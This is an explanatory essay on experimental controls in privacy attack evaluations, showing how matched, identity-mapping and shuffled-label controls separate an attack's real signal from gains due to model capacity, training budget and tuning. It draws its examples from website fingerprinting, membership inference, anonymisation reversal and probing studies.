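# Controlling for model capacity and training budget in attack evaluations

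## What an attack evaluation measures and what can inflate it

An inference attack is an attempt to work out a hidden fact from data that a computer system exposes. The hidden fact might be which web page someone opened, or whether a hospital used a given patient's record to train a diagnostic model. Researchers run these attacks to estimate how much a system leaks. Many of the attacks are themselves trained models, which makes their scores hard to interpret. A new attack may score higher than an old one because it exploits information that the old one missed, or just because it is a larger model that was trained for longer and tuned more carefully.

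In website fingerprinting, for example, a person browses through an encrypted tunnel such as the Tor anonymity network, and an eavesdropper sees only the timing, size and direction of the packets. Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, divides the attack into two phases. The attacker first loads a set of pages on their own computer, records the traffic, reduces each recording to numerical features such as packet counts and total loading time, and trains a classifier to identify the page from these features. The attacker then records the victim's traffic and runs the classifier on it.

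Here the target is the protected connection, the observation is the packet sequence, and the secret is the page. Other inference attacks have the same parts. The attack classifier is the trained model that outputs the guess. The attack pipeline is the whole procedure from observation to guess, including feature extraction and any other modules. A success metric turns many guesses into one score. Cherubin represents the attacker as a pair, a feature set and a training algorithm, which is useful because an attack can improve in either one separately.

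### Scores, and the guess that needs no attack

In membership inference, the target is a trained model and the secret is whether a particular record was in its training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018) set this up as a game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. An experimenter draws a training set, trains a model on it and flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker has to say which it is. Because both kinds of record come from the same distribution, an attacker without the model is right half the time, and any accuracy reliably above that is leakage.

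Few secrets outside the laboratory are fair coins. If 90% of the people in a dataset share some attribute, an attacker who always guesses the common value is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing from the system. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such games, therefore prefer a metric called advantage:

Adv = (Pr(correct) − G) / (1 − G)

G is the success rate of an attacker who uses only prior knowledge, not the model. With G at 90%, an attack that is right 92% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. G can be hard to estimate because nobody knows exactly what a real attacker knows. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, avoids this problem by drawing everyone's sensitive value uniformly at random before computing the statistics, so G is known exactly.

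The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compared two older attacks with accuracies of 59.5% and 53.5%. The less accurate attack found more true members at very low false-positive rates, which matter most to an attacker who wants to be sure about a few people. A comparison of attacks should therefore use one metric, chosen before anyone sees the scores.

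### Why a score can rise

A better signal, more capacity or a larger budget can each raise an attack's score. The signal is the information that the attack is said to exploit, such as gradients or the position of a word. Capacity is the range of functions the attack model can fit, which people usually approximate by counting parameters. The budget is the training steps, data, auxiliary models, queries and tuning trials that the attacker uses.

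Results for WTF-PAD, a defence that hides browsing patterns by adding dummy packets, show how much the attacker's model can matter. *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015) introduced the defence and tested it in an open world, where the victim may also visit pages that the attacker does not monitor. It reported that WTF-PAD reduced the classifier to random guessing. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018) applied a deep convolutional network to traffic with the same defence. In the open world, the network's positive identifications were right 96% of the time, and it caught 68% of the visits to monitored pages. When the victim could visit only pages on a fixed list, its accuracy was above 90%. The network also learned its own features from the traffic, so the newer attack changed both the classifier and the representation of the observation, and these results do not show how much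 each change contributed.

A larger training budget can raise an attack's score even when the attack uses the same signal. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked a 140-million-parameter language model with an existing method that uses reference models, stand-ins that the attacker trains with and without a given record to learn how the record's loss shifts. They measured success by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Going from 1 reference model to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. A rival attack with 64 reference models would have looked like an advance over this one with a single reference model, even if its signal were no better.

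Tuning is the least visible factor that can inflate an attack's results. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) cites work by Melis and colleagues, who showed that better tuning explained a series of gains that earlier papers had credited to new architectures. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020) found that accuracy differed by as much as 5% even between experts, depending on how they tuned, which is more than the margin by which many published attacks beat earlier ones.

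### The arms of a comparison

Separating these causes takes more than two runs. An arm is one version of the attack in a controlled comparison, differing from the others in a stated way. Five of them come up again and again:

- The baseline is the existing attack, without the new signal and without whatever else came along with it.
- The full attack is the new one, with the signal and all the additions.
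- The matched control has the architecture and budget of the full attack but not the signal.
- The shuffled control is the full attack run on a signal (or trained on labels) that the experimenter has randomly reassigned, so that the format survives and the link to the secret does not.
- The no-signal baseline is the best guess available from general knowledge of the data; its success rate is the G in the formula above.

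A matched control differs from the no-signal baseline because it still receives the rest of the observation and can perform well using it. The two should perform the same only when the signal is the whole observation. When the new component is a module in front of the classifier, the matched control can be an identity-mapping control, in which the module returns its input unchanged.

Some of the clearest recent examples come from outside security. *Expanding the Quality-Coverage Frontier with Competitive Flow Matching* (2026) trains an image generator with extra inputs and a competition between several candidate outputs. Its control has the same architecture, parameter count and amount of further training, but no competition. The control stayed close to the original model, so the extra parameters did not explain the gain.

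*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (2026) gives a careful example of a shuffling control. Its method merges several specialised models into one, using three computed signals to decide which weights each specialist may occupy. The experimenters permuted or randomised these signals while holding the total number of occupied weights fixed. Randomising all three returned the merged model to its starting point. When they randomised one at a time, even the most damaging change left between 10.6% and 16.6% of the gain, so a partly shuffled control still contains useful information.

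A third option is to train on noise. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) gives models that read brain recordings the same extra training on noise as on real recordings. In one pair of runs, training on noise moved the model's weights almost exactly as far as training on the recordings did. The study attributes a gain to the recordings only if they beat the noise by more than 3 points on average and in at least four of five repetitions.

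A poorly matched control can also inflate a result. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) proposes a way to find the layers of a language model where a concept settles, and tests it by comparing the damage from disabling those layers with the damage from disabling control layers. The method had a 41.9-point advantage in the first comparison, but the control disabled only one layer, on average about a third of the way through the network, while the method disabled several, extending almost to the end of the network. When the control disabled one depth-matched layer for each layer the method chose, the advantage fell to a few points at most.

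### Splitting a gain

With a matched control in hand, the arithmetic is short:

full attack − baseline = (matched control − baseline) + (full attack − matched control)

The first bracket is what capacity and budget contribute, and the second is what the signal adds. The equation holds for any control, including a bad one, so anything the control fails to match ends up in the second bracket and is wrongly counted as signal.

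In a hypothetical attack on a yes-or-no secret with even odds, the baseline is right 62% of the time, the matched control 68% and the full attack 71%. Of the 9-point gain, 6 points come from capacity and training steps and 3 from the signal. A paper that reported only the baseline and the full attack could lead readers to credit the signal with all 9 points. A real study would also need a confidence interval for the 3 points. Converting accuracy to advantage gives 0.24, 0.36 and 0.42, and the signal still accounts for one third of the gain.

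That split adds capacity first and the signal second. Suppose a fourth arm gives the signal to the small baseline model and scores 67%. Counted in this order, the signal adds 5 points and capacity adds 4. Both counts are correct, but they differ because the larger model could already extract from the observation some of the information that the signal provides directly. If the fourth arm had scored 63%, it would have shown instead that the small model could hardly use the signal and needed more capacity to benefit from it.

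The problem is familiar in finance, where analysts divide a portfolio's return among the decisions behind it. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an extreme case with two features, where the one the analyst adds first receives all the credit. The effects of separate improvements can also overlap heavily in machine learning. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured several improvements to language-model training one by one. Multiplying the individual savings gave an expected 21.7-fold reduction in computation, but the improvements combined gave a 7.9-fold reduction.

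One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that every order of adding the components splits the total exactly, and that the Shapley value averages each component's contribution over all orders. With the fourth arm at 67%, the Shapley value is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points for the signal and (6 + 4)/2 = 5 points for capacity. This method requires more arms, 2^k for k components.

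For most attack papers, the difference between the full attack and the matched control is probably the better number to report, because it describes the attack someone proposes to run. This comparison is a leave-one-out ablation, which removes one component from the finished system and measures the drop in performance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result holds for the benchmark used and does not show that the components are independent. Running the fourth arm helps check their independence and takes little extra work.

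### What processing can and cannot add

Many new attacks insert a processing step between the observation and the classifier: a denoiser, say, or an encoder. Information theory limits what such a step can do. Call the secret Y, the observation X and the processed observation t(X). The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality then reads

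I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing an observation cannot add information about the secret. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that it also cannot lower the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach.

The inequality assumes that t(X) depends on the secret only through X. A module trained on outside data meets this condition because that data concerns the population, not this particular secret. A module that sends new queries to the target may not meet it, because the replies can be new observations.

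Processing data often helps real classifiers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains why with encrypted messages. The ciphertext holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but no ordinary language model can read it, and decryption makes the information usable. The paper defines V-information, which measures how much better a restricted family of models V can predict a target Y when it sees an observation X. Decrypting the message raises V-information from about zero, and so does enlarging V to include models that can decrypt it. An attack score also measures usable information, so it depends on the models and training available to the attacker as well as on the observation.

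A shortage of training data has a similar effect. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of points by estimating their centres from examples. They proved that projecting the points to fewer dimensions, along directions that keep the two centres apart, lowers an approximation of the classifier's error for any finite, balanced training set. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples per class, at the weaker of the two class separations they simulated, their formula gives an error of about 26.0%. Halving the dimensions lowers it to about 24.5%. The Bayes error is 22.7% in both cases, and the benefit shrinks to zero as the training set grows. They saw the same rise and fall in the benefit when they put a denoiser in front of an image classifier.

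When a denoiser or an encoder improves an attack on an unchanged observation, the system leaks no more than before. The attacker has become better at extracting the leaked information. More training examples or a larger classifier might have improved the attack as much, and testing this requires a comparison arm without the added component but with the same model capacity and training budget.

### Measuring risk and attributing a gain

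People run attack evaluations to find out either how much the strongest attacker could learn or whether a particular signal causes a particular gain.

An evaluation meant to measure risk should allow the attacker any capacity and any budget, because a weak attack makes a leaky system look safe. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out whether earlier attacks on language models failed because they were weak or because of a real limit. They couldn't have answered that question by matching the budgets of older attacks. Their strong attack beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

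Instead of training attack models, Cherubin estimates the Bayes error for website fingerprinting from data. He estimated that no classifier could get below 48.6% error against WTF-PAD on a closed list of pages, but Deep Fingerprinting's error was under 10%. The two studies used different collections of traffic, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is probably mainly because Cherubin's limit applies to a chosen set of hand-made features, and the network learned others. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) reports both trained attacks and information-theoretic estimates, which avoids relying on either alone.

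Risk also depends on the assumed attacker. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) separates an audit mode, in which an auditor looks for the worst-case leak, from an attack mode, in which a realistic attacker has no true membership labels for calibration. It builds a version of each method for each mode, because an auditor's method tends to beat an attacker's for reasons unrelated to its design.

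Attribution needs the opposite discipline. There the absolute score hardly matters, and everything except the signal has to be equal across the arms.

The invented attack shows what goes wrong when one answer is used in place of the other. Its risk figure is 71%, or more if a stronger attack exists, and the matched control doesn't change that. But suppose the system's owner attributes the 9-point gain to the signal and pays for a defence that hides it. An attacker who keeps the larger model and the longer training still gets 68%, so the defence lowers the figure by just 3 points.

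## A denoising network before a person recogniser: the identity-mapping control

An identity-mapping control tests whether an attack with an added module gains from what the module does or only from having more layers to train. In *AnonyNoise*, Bendig, Schuster and colleagues (2024) ran an attack of this kind on recordings from event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of full images. People find such recordings hard to read, but neural networks can still recognise individuals in them. The paper's defence is a small network trained to add noise that hides who is in a recording but leaves their gestures recognisable. The attack tries to remove that noise.

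The attacker's task is person re-identification: given one recording, find another of the same person in a gallery. The recogniser is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, which turns each recording into 256 numbers so that recordings of the same person end up close together. The main test uses a dataset of people making hand gestures, with 23 people for training and 6 others for testing. Bendig and colleagues first train the recogniser on clean recordings, then retrain it on noisy ones. For the inversion attack they place a denoising network in front of it and train the two jointly:

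minimise over D and R: L_id(R(D(x′)), y) + λ‖D(x′) − x‖²

Here x is a clean recording, x′ its noisy version, y the person, D the denoiser and R the recogniser. L_id is the recognition loss, which penalises wrong names and pulls recordings of the same person together. The second term is the squared error between the denoised recording and the clean one. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the paper does not give its value.

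The recogniser finds the right person 98.33% of the time on clean recordings. On protected ones it does much worse, and the denoiser helps only in some cases:

| Protection | Recogniser alone | With denoiser | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 32 | 60.00% | 58.33% | −1.67 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 64 | 61.67% | 61.67% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 128 | 50.00% | 61.67% | +11.67 |
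| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 256 | 36.67% | 41.67% | +5.00 |
| AnonyNoise | 40.00% | 41.67% | +1.67 |

Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/60, so the test probably had 60 queries, which would make the largest gain seven more correct answers. If we treat the two arms as independent samples, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −6 to +29 points. A query-by-query comparison might narrow it, but all the queries come from the same six people. The gain may not be real, and if it is, we can't tell from the paper's comparison what caused it.

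Both arms used the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate, and both ran for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), so the comparison was fair in the amount of retraining. However, the recogniser-only arm had no extra layers. Its first round of training included clean recordings, but it was never trained on them paired with their noisy versions.

How much capacity the denoiser added is unclear, because the paper does not give the widths of its 15 convolutional layers, which use 3×3 filters. With 64 channels per layer, it would have about half a million weights, or 2% of ResNet50's 26 million. With 256 channels, it would have 7.7 million. Even the narrow version, though small by weight count, would need about 8 billion multiplications per recording, several times as many as ResNet50, because it works at full resolution throughout.

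### Building the control

Denoising cannot add information about the person in a test recording, so a gain could come from more training steps, more layers, or the matched clean recordings that the attacker trains on. Each possible explanation needs its own experimental arm. Bendig and colleagues did not run an identity-mapping control as such, so the design below adapts their pipeline to include one.

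**A fixed identity** tests the training steps. The module returns its input unchanged, D(x′) = x′, and only the recogniser learns:

minimise over R: L_id(R(x′), y)

The identity-mapping control trains for as many steps as the full attack. The paper's comparison arm does too, so extra steps alone do not explain the gain. I would be more confident of that with a second run of, say, 400 epochs, because two networks trained together may converge at a different rate from one.

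Comparisons like this depend heavily on whether the recogniser was retrained on degraded data. *Learning degraded image classification with restoration data fidelity* (2021) found that a restoration network helped an image classifier trained on clean images but hurt one trained on degraded images. In *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018), training and testing directly on degraded images gave better accuracy than cleaning the images first. An attack paper that compared its denoiser with a recogniser trained only on clean data could therefore report a gain that retraining alone would match or exceed.

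**A trainable identity** tests the extra layers. The module has the same architecture as the denoiser, but it first learns to copy its input:

minimise over D: ‖D(x′) − x′‖²

It then trains jointly with the recogniser, for the same number of steps as in the full attack, on the recognition loss alone:

minimise over D and R: L_id(R(D(x′)), y)

This arm never uses clean recordings as targets. Its improvement over the fixed identity measures what the extra layers contribute, and the full attack's improvement over this arm measures what the clean targets contribute. If this arm scores as well as the full attack, an attacker does not need the clean targets.

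One way to start from an exact copy is to write the module as D(x′) = x′ + g(x′) and initialise the last layer of g to zero. The full attack then needs the same form, or the two arms will differ in architecture. A stricter variant keeps the penalty λ‖D(x′) − x′‖² during joint training. This gives the control two loss terms, like the full attack, but also keeps the module close to the identity mapping, so much of the added capacity goes unused.

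**Mismatched pairs** test whether the clean targets have to be the right ones. The experimenter shuffles the clean recordings with a random permutation π, so that each noisy recording i gets some other recording's clean version as its target:

minimise over D and R: L_id(R(D(x′ᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ‖D(x′ᵢ) − x_π(i)‖²

This arm uses the same network, data and form of loss as the full attack. If it performs as well as the full attack, correct pairing did not produce the gain.

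A poor score from this arm is harder to interpret. When the target is unrelated to the input, the output with the lowest squared error is the average clean recording, which is the same for everyone. The second term therefore pushes the denoiser to remove the information that identifies the person, and the arm may do worse than having no module. Subtracting its score from the full attack's would then exaggerate the value of pairing, so the trainable identity is the safer reference.

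Shuffling only among recordings of the same gesture does less damage, because the average keeps the gesture's general shape. Shuffling among recordings of the same person would be a mistake, because the average would then differ from person to person and the denoiser would receive the identity labels a second time through its targets.

Suppose the trainable identity reached 59% at a standard deviation of 128. The extra layers would then account for 9 of the 11.67 points and the clean targets for the other 2.67, which is fewer than two queries out of 60. Narrowing the confidence interval for a difference to plus or minus 5 points would take roughly 770 independent queries per arm.

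### How the control can mislead

If removing noise helps to recognise people, the recognition loss alone may teach a trainable identity module to remove it. A control that performs as well as the full attack would then show that clean targets are unnecessary, but not that denoising is useless. Turgeman and Tirer give some reason to expect that clean targets are unnecessary. Their main denoiser learned from 15,000 clean images outside the classifier's training set, but a second version, trained with a loss that estimates the error from noisy images alone, gave similar results. The experimenter can measure how far the control's output is from the clean recordings on held-out data. If that distance falls during joint training, the control has learned to denoise.

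Pretraining also changes where the attack starts. A module pretrained to copy its input initially gives the recogniser the kind of recordings it already works on. A randomly initialised denoiser initially gives it meaningless input, and the recogniser may lose some of what it learned before the denoiser improves. The control could then outperform the full attack because of its better start. Starting the full attack from the same pretrained module removes this difference. The pretraining steps should count towards both budgets.

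Some modules cannot copy their input well. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) reversed face anonymisation with a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it, which makes an exact copy difficult. A control with this architecture might score badly only because it blurs the image. Before joint training, the experimenter should freeze the pretrained module and check that the recogniser performs as well with it as without it.

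Networks with the same number of parameters can differ in effective capacity. One of the anonymisation methods in *Fantômas* cuts a face into blocks and shuffles them in a fixed order. Todt and colleagues' network almost completely reversed this because it has a layer that connects every part of the image to every other part. Without that layer it failed, as did Pix2Pix, a general image-to-image network. Each convolution combines only pixels in a small neighbourhood, so adding parameters within the same neighbourhoods would not have moved a block across the face. A smaller network with a suitable architecture can therefore be the stronger attacker, so a control should keep both the architecture and the parameter count the same.

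### Identity baselines with a frozen recogniser

When the recogniser stays frozen, a fixed identity mapping needs no training. Its score is the recogniser's score on the data without denoising, which many papers already report under another name.

Ahmad, Morerio and Del Bue (2023), in *Person Re-Identification without Identification via Event Anonymization*, trained a network to undo their own event-camera anonymiser, using pairs of anonymised and original recordings. They reconstructed images from the network's output and passed them to an existing retrieval model. That model ranked the right person first 67.8% of the time without protection, 8.9% with protection and 9.1% after the inversion attack. With 11 people in the test set, guessing is right about 9% of the time, so the inversion gained nothing measurable. But the retrieval model could not adapt to the inverter's output, as it can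 under the joint training in AnonyNoise.

An inverter can also fail because it trained badly, and testing it on a second task helps to rule this out. In *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025), an inversion network restored a classifier's ability to recognise actions in anonymised video, but predictions of private attributes stayed at chance. The network's success on actions makes its failure on private attributes more informative. AnonyNoise reports a weaker result of the same kind, in which the denoiser raised gesture accuracy by 3.79 points and re-identification by 1.67.

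*Fantômas* compares reversal with two simpler attacks. "Naive" recognition matches anonymised faces against clear reference photographs, so it is the same attack with an identity mapping in place of the reversal network. "Parrot" recognition uses anonymised reference photographs instead. Reversal improved on naive recognition for most of the 15 methods tested, and the paper classes 11 of the 15 as at least partly reversible. Parrot recognition did better than reversal against eye masks and three methods that replace or average much of the face. Todt and colleagues suggest that a wrongly reconstructed face is worse for a recogniser than a missing one. The same question now applies to event-camera data, for which *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams* (2026) introduced a generative anonymiser.

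These comparisons do not isolate the value of paired data, because the reversal attacker is the only one that has matched clear and anonymised photographs and also the only one that trains an extra network. Todt and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the mismatched-pairs arm. They tested on faces with one strength of blur and trained the reversal network on other strengths, or on noise and pixelation. Accuracy fell as the training and test anonymisation became less alike, which shows that the network learned something specific to the blur. The experiment does not show whether the network needed correct pairs, because each training photograph still had its own clear version as its target.

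The clearest published identity baseline comes from work on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that language systems use to represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings from different models are usually incompatible. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which learns to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one without matched examples. An attacker who steals a database of embeddings could then use tools made for the known model on them. The paper's baseline is F(x) = x, which treats the stolen embeddings as if they already belonged to the known model.

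The measure was how often a translated embedding was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. For models with different underlying architectures, the identity baseline scored 0% and vec2vec scored between 82% and 100%, so leaving the embeddings unchanged cannot explain the result. For the six pairings among three models that share the BERT architecture, the identity baseline scored 99% to 100%, so vec2vec had almost no room to improve on this measure.

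The baseline matters even more for the attack itself. Jha and colleagues tried to infer diseases from embedded medical records, counting a success if any of the top ten guesses was right. In all six same-architecture pairings, the attack succeeded more often on the original embeddings than on the translated ones, by 63% to 37% in one pairing. On tweets, translation raised the success rate in all six. An average over all model pairs would have hidden the cases where the attacker should skip translation.

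F(x) = x has no trainable parameters, so it cannot test the effect of capacity. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) provides some evidence by replacing the translation network with a single linear map, which for these models is a 768×768 matrix. It matches or beats vec2vec's reported accuracy on nearly all pairs, using 60,000 sentences where vec2vec used 2 million. It runs in under ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. The map comes from a different algorithm, so this is not a matched control, but it makes a large network an unlikely explanation for vec2vec's success. Tuning mattered more than network size, and in one pairing where the full method scored 91%, vec2vec without hyperparameter tuning scored 0%.

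### Varying what survives anonymisation

An experimenter can also keep the attack the same and change the information it receives. *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that anonymises people by redrawing them with an image generator. To make the new person fit the scene, the generator follows the outline, edges and depth map of the original. The attacker trains a ResNet50 to give similar representations to original and redrawn photographs of the same person, then searches a database of originals for the closest match.

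Lorenz and colleagues made four versions of the anonymised data and trained the same attack on each, with about 100 people in the test set. The attack identified 72.1% of redrawn photographs when the generator followed both edges and depth, 65.8% with depth only, 64.0% with edges only and 21.7% with just the outline. The architecture was the same each time and the datasets were about the same size, so capacity can't explain the 50-point drop between the first version and the last.

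The experiment does not separate edges from depth, because photographs redrawn from depth alone kept the original edges almost as well. The attack may also sometimes match a picture to its own edited copy rather than recognise the person, because the database seems to include the photographs that the generator redrew. With a single reference photograph per person, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 22.4% in the best case and from 21.7% to 3.2% with the outline only. Having fewer references makes any search harder, but accuracy would also be expected to drop if some matches were to the source photograph.

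The same paper shows how much the attacker's model and training can matter. On the larger main dataset, a network with 86 million parameters scored 58.6%, against 56.9% for ResNet50 with 26 million. Raising ResNet50's batch size from 16 to 128 increased its score from 39.0% to 68.1%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the training loss separates similar people, moved the score from 0.7% to 61.1%. With a badly tuned attack, edges and depth would have seemed to reveal almost nothing. Using the same settings for all four versions keeps the comparison fair, as long as the best settings are similar for each.

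A final experiment varied the attacker's training data. Lorenz and colleagues trained a recogniser only on edge maps of ordinary photographs, then applied it to edge maps of redrawn ones. The right person was among the top ten matches 4.9% of the time with the better of two edge detectors and 0.6% with the other. Ten random guesses among 3,421 people would include the right person about 0.3% of the time, so the weaker attack was about twice as good as chance. The paper uses a chance rate of 0.03%, which is for a single guess and would make that attack 20 times as good as chance. When the attacker also trained on edge maps of redrawn photographs, the better detector's score rose from 4.9% to 50.5%.

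## Classifiers that read hidden representations: control tasks and random labels

As a neural network computes its output, it turns each word or image into lists of numbers, called activations or hidden representations. A probe is a classifier trained on these numbers to recover some property of the input, while the network stays fixed. Researchers use probes to test, for example, whether a language model represents grammar. An attacker who obtains someone's activations could use a probe to infer a private attribute, such as a diagnosis. The attacker would run texts labeled with diagnoses through the same network, train a probe to predict the diagnosis from the activations, and apply it to the victim's activations.

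A high score in either case could mean that the probe found the property in the representation, or that it memorised the answers for familiar inputs. An identity-mapping control does not help, because there is no added module to replace. Probing studies mostly change the labels instead.

### Random tags for words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on the words around it. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which means assigning each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective.

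The control task keeps the sentences, the vectors and the 45 tags but makes the labels meaningless. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, the experimenter draws one tag at random, with common tags more likely so that the overall mix stays similar. Every occurrence of the word then carries that tag, in training and test data alike. If "dog" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. For words that never occurred in training it can only guess, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang then define

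selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

Adding a hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. This shows that the larger probe could tag most real words by looking them up, but does not prove that it does.

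The second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, as a subject depends on its verb. In the control version, each distinct word is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which compares two words' vectors through a single matrix, had 89.0% accuracy on the real task and a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with two hidden layers had 93.9% accuracy but a selectivity of only 1.9. Here the larger probe is clearly better at the real task, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some of what ELMo represents about syntax.

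They also tried to make large probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual remedy, did not help with tagging. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by 0.1 points.

Parameter counts are again a poor guide to capacity. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the smaller nonlinear probe has about 11,000 weights, while the full linear probe has about 46,000. The smaller probe still got 80.6% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% for the full linear probe. A linear probe restricted to rank 10, which also has about 11,000 weights, got 64.0%, so the nonlinear step between the layers evidently helps with memorising.

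An attack evaluation can use the same design whenever the same units, such as people, appear in both the training and test data. If the attacker infers an attribute from people's messages, the experimenter gives each person a random value of that attribute and labels all of their messages with it. A classifier that recovers these random values from new messages by the same people can recognise individuals, and this may account for some of its success on the real attribute.

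### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the representation, and H(T|R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody knows H(T|R) exactly, but a probe provides an upper limit. Its cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which the correct tag surprises it, equals H(T|R) plus a penalty for the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

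I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the most accurate bound. Deliberately using a weak probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also see a false choice between saying that the representation encodes the property and saying that the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict the tag from the representation only if the representation carries information about the tag.

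They also object that control tasks don't resemble language. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

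Hewitt and Liang also noticed that their hidden-layer probe often labelled singular names ending in "s" as plurals, and took this as a sign that unselective probes combine features in misleading ways. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more accurate probe makes fewer errors overall, so researchers who want to avoid misreading a representation should use it.

Pimentel and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of their own definition. BERT, the language model they studied, almost never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, however much or little BERT has learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a good representation may make information easier to extract, and that simple probes may detect this, but they say the field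 still lacked a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

In place of control tasks they propose control functions. A control function c removes something from the representation, and the gain is the information that disappears with it:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

In the experiments, c replaced BERT's vector for a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word from a model called fastText. Each estimate used the best of 50 probes trained with randomly chosen settings, so BERT and fastText had the same tuning budget. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and the best probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations it did better in all eleven, but by 12%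 at most.

In Turkish, the fixed vectors did better than BERT by 0.13 bits. The true gain from BERT cannot be negative, because the control function only removes information, so the probes on BERT must have fallen further short of their limit than the probes on the fixed vectors. Even the best of 50 tuned probes can be too weak to give a lower bound close to the true value.

I think each side is right about a different question in attack evaluations. Measuring risk calls for the strongest probe, since no real attacker would refrain from memorising. When the question is whether a particular signal explains an attack's success, the gain works like a matched control, because it compares the probe with one of the same kind, tuned the same way, that has less information.

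### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it, since no language model has been trained on their random tags. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether control accuracy is a property of the probe. They ran the tagging task and its random version on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and on a copy with its weights reset to random values.

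Besides two ordinary probes, they tried prompting, which trains a sequence of vectors placed in front of the text. GPT-2 then outputs the tag itself, without a separate classifier.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity (points) | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% | 35.76% |
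| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% | 7.66% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods. On the untrained network, however, it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the hidden-layer probe reaches 47.89%. This second control therefore suggests that prompting learns the least on its own.

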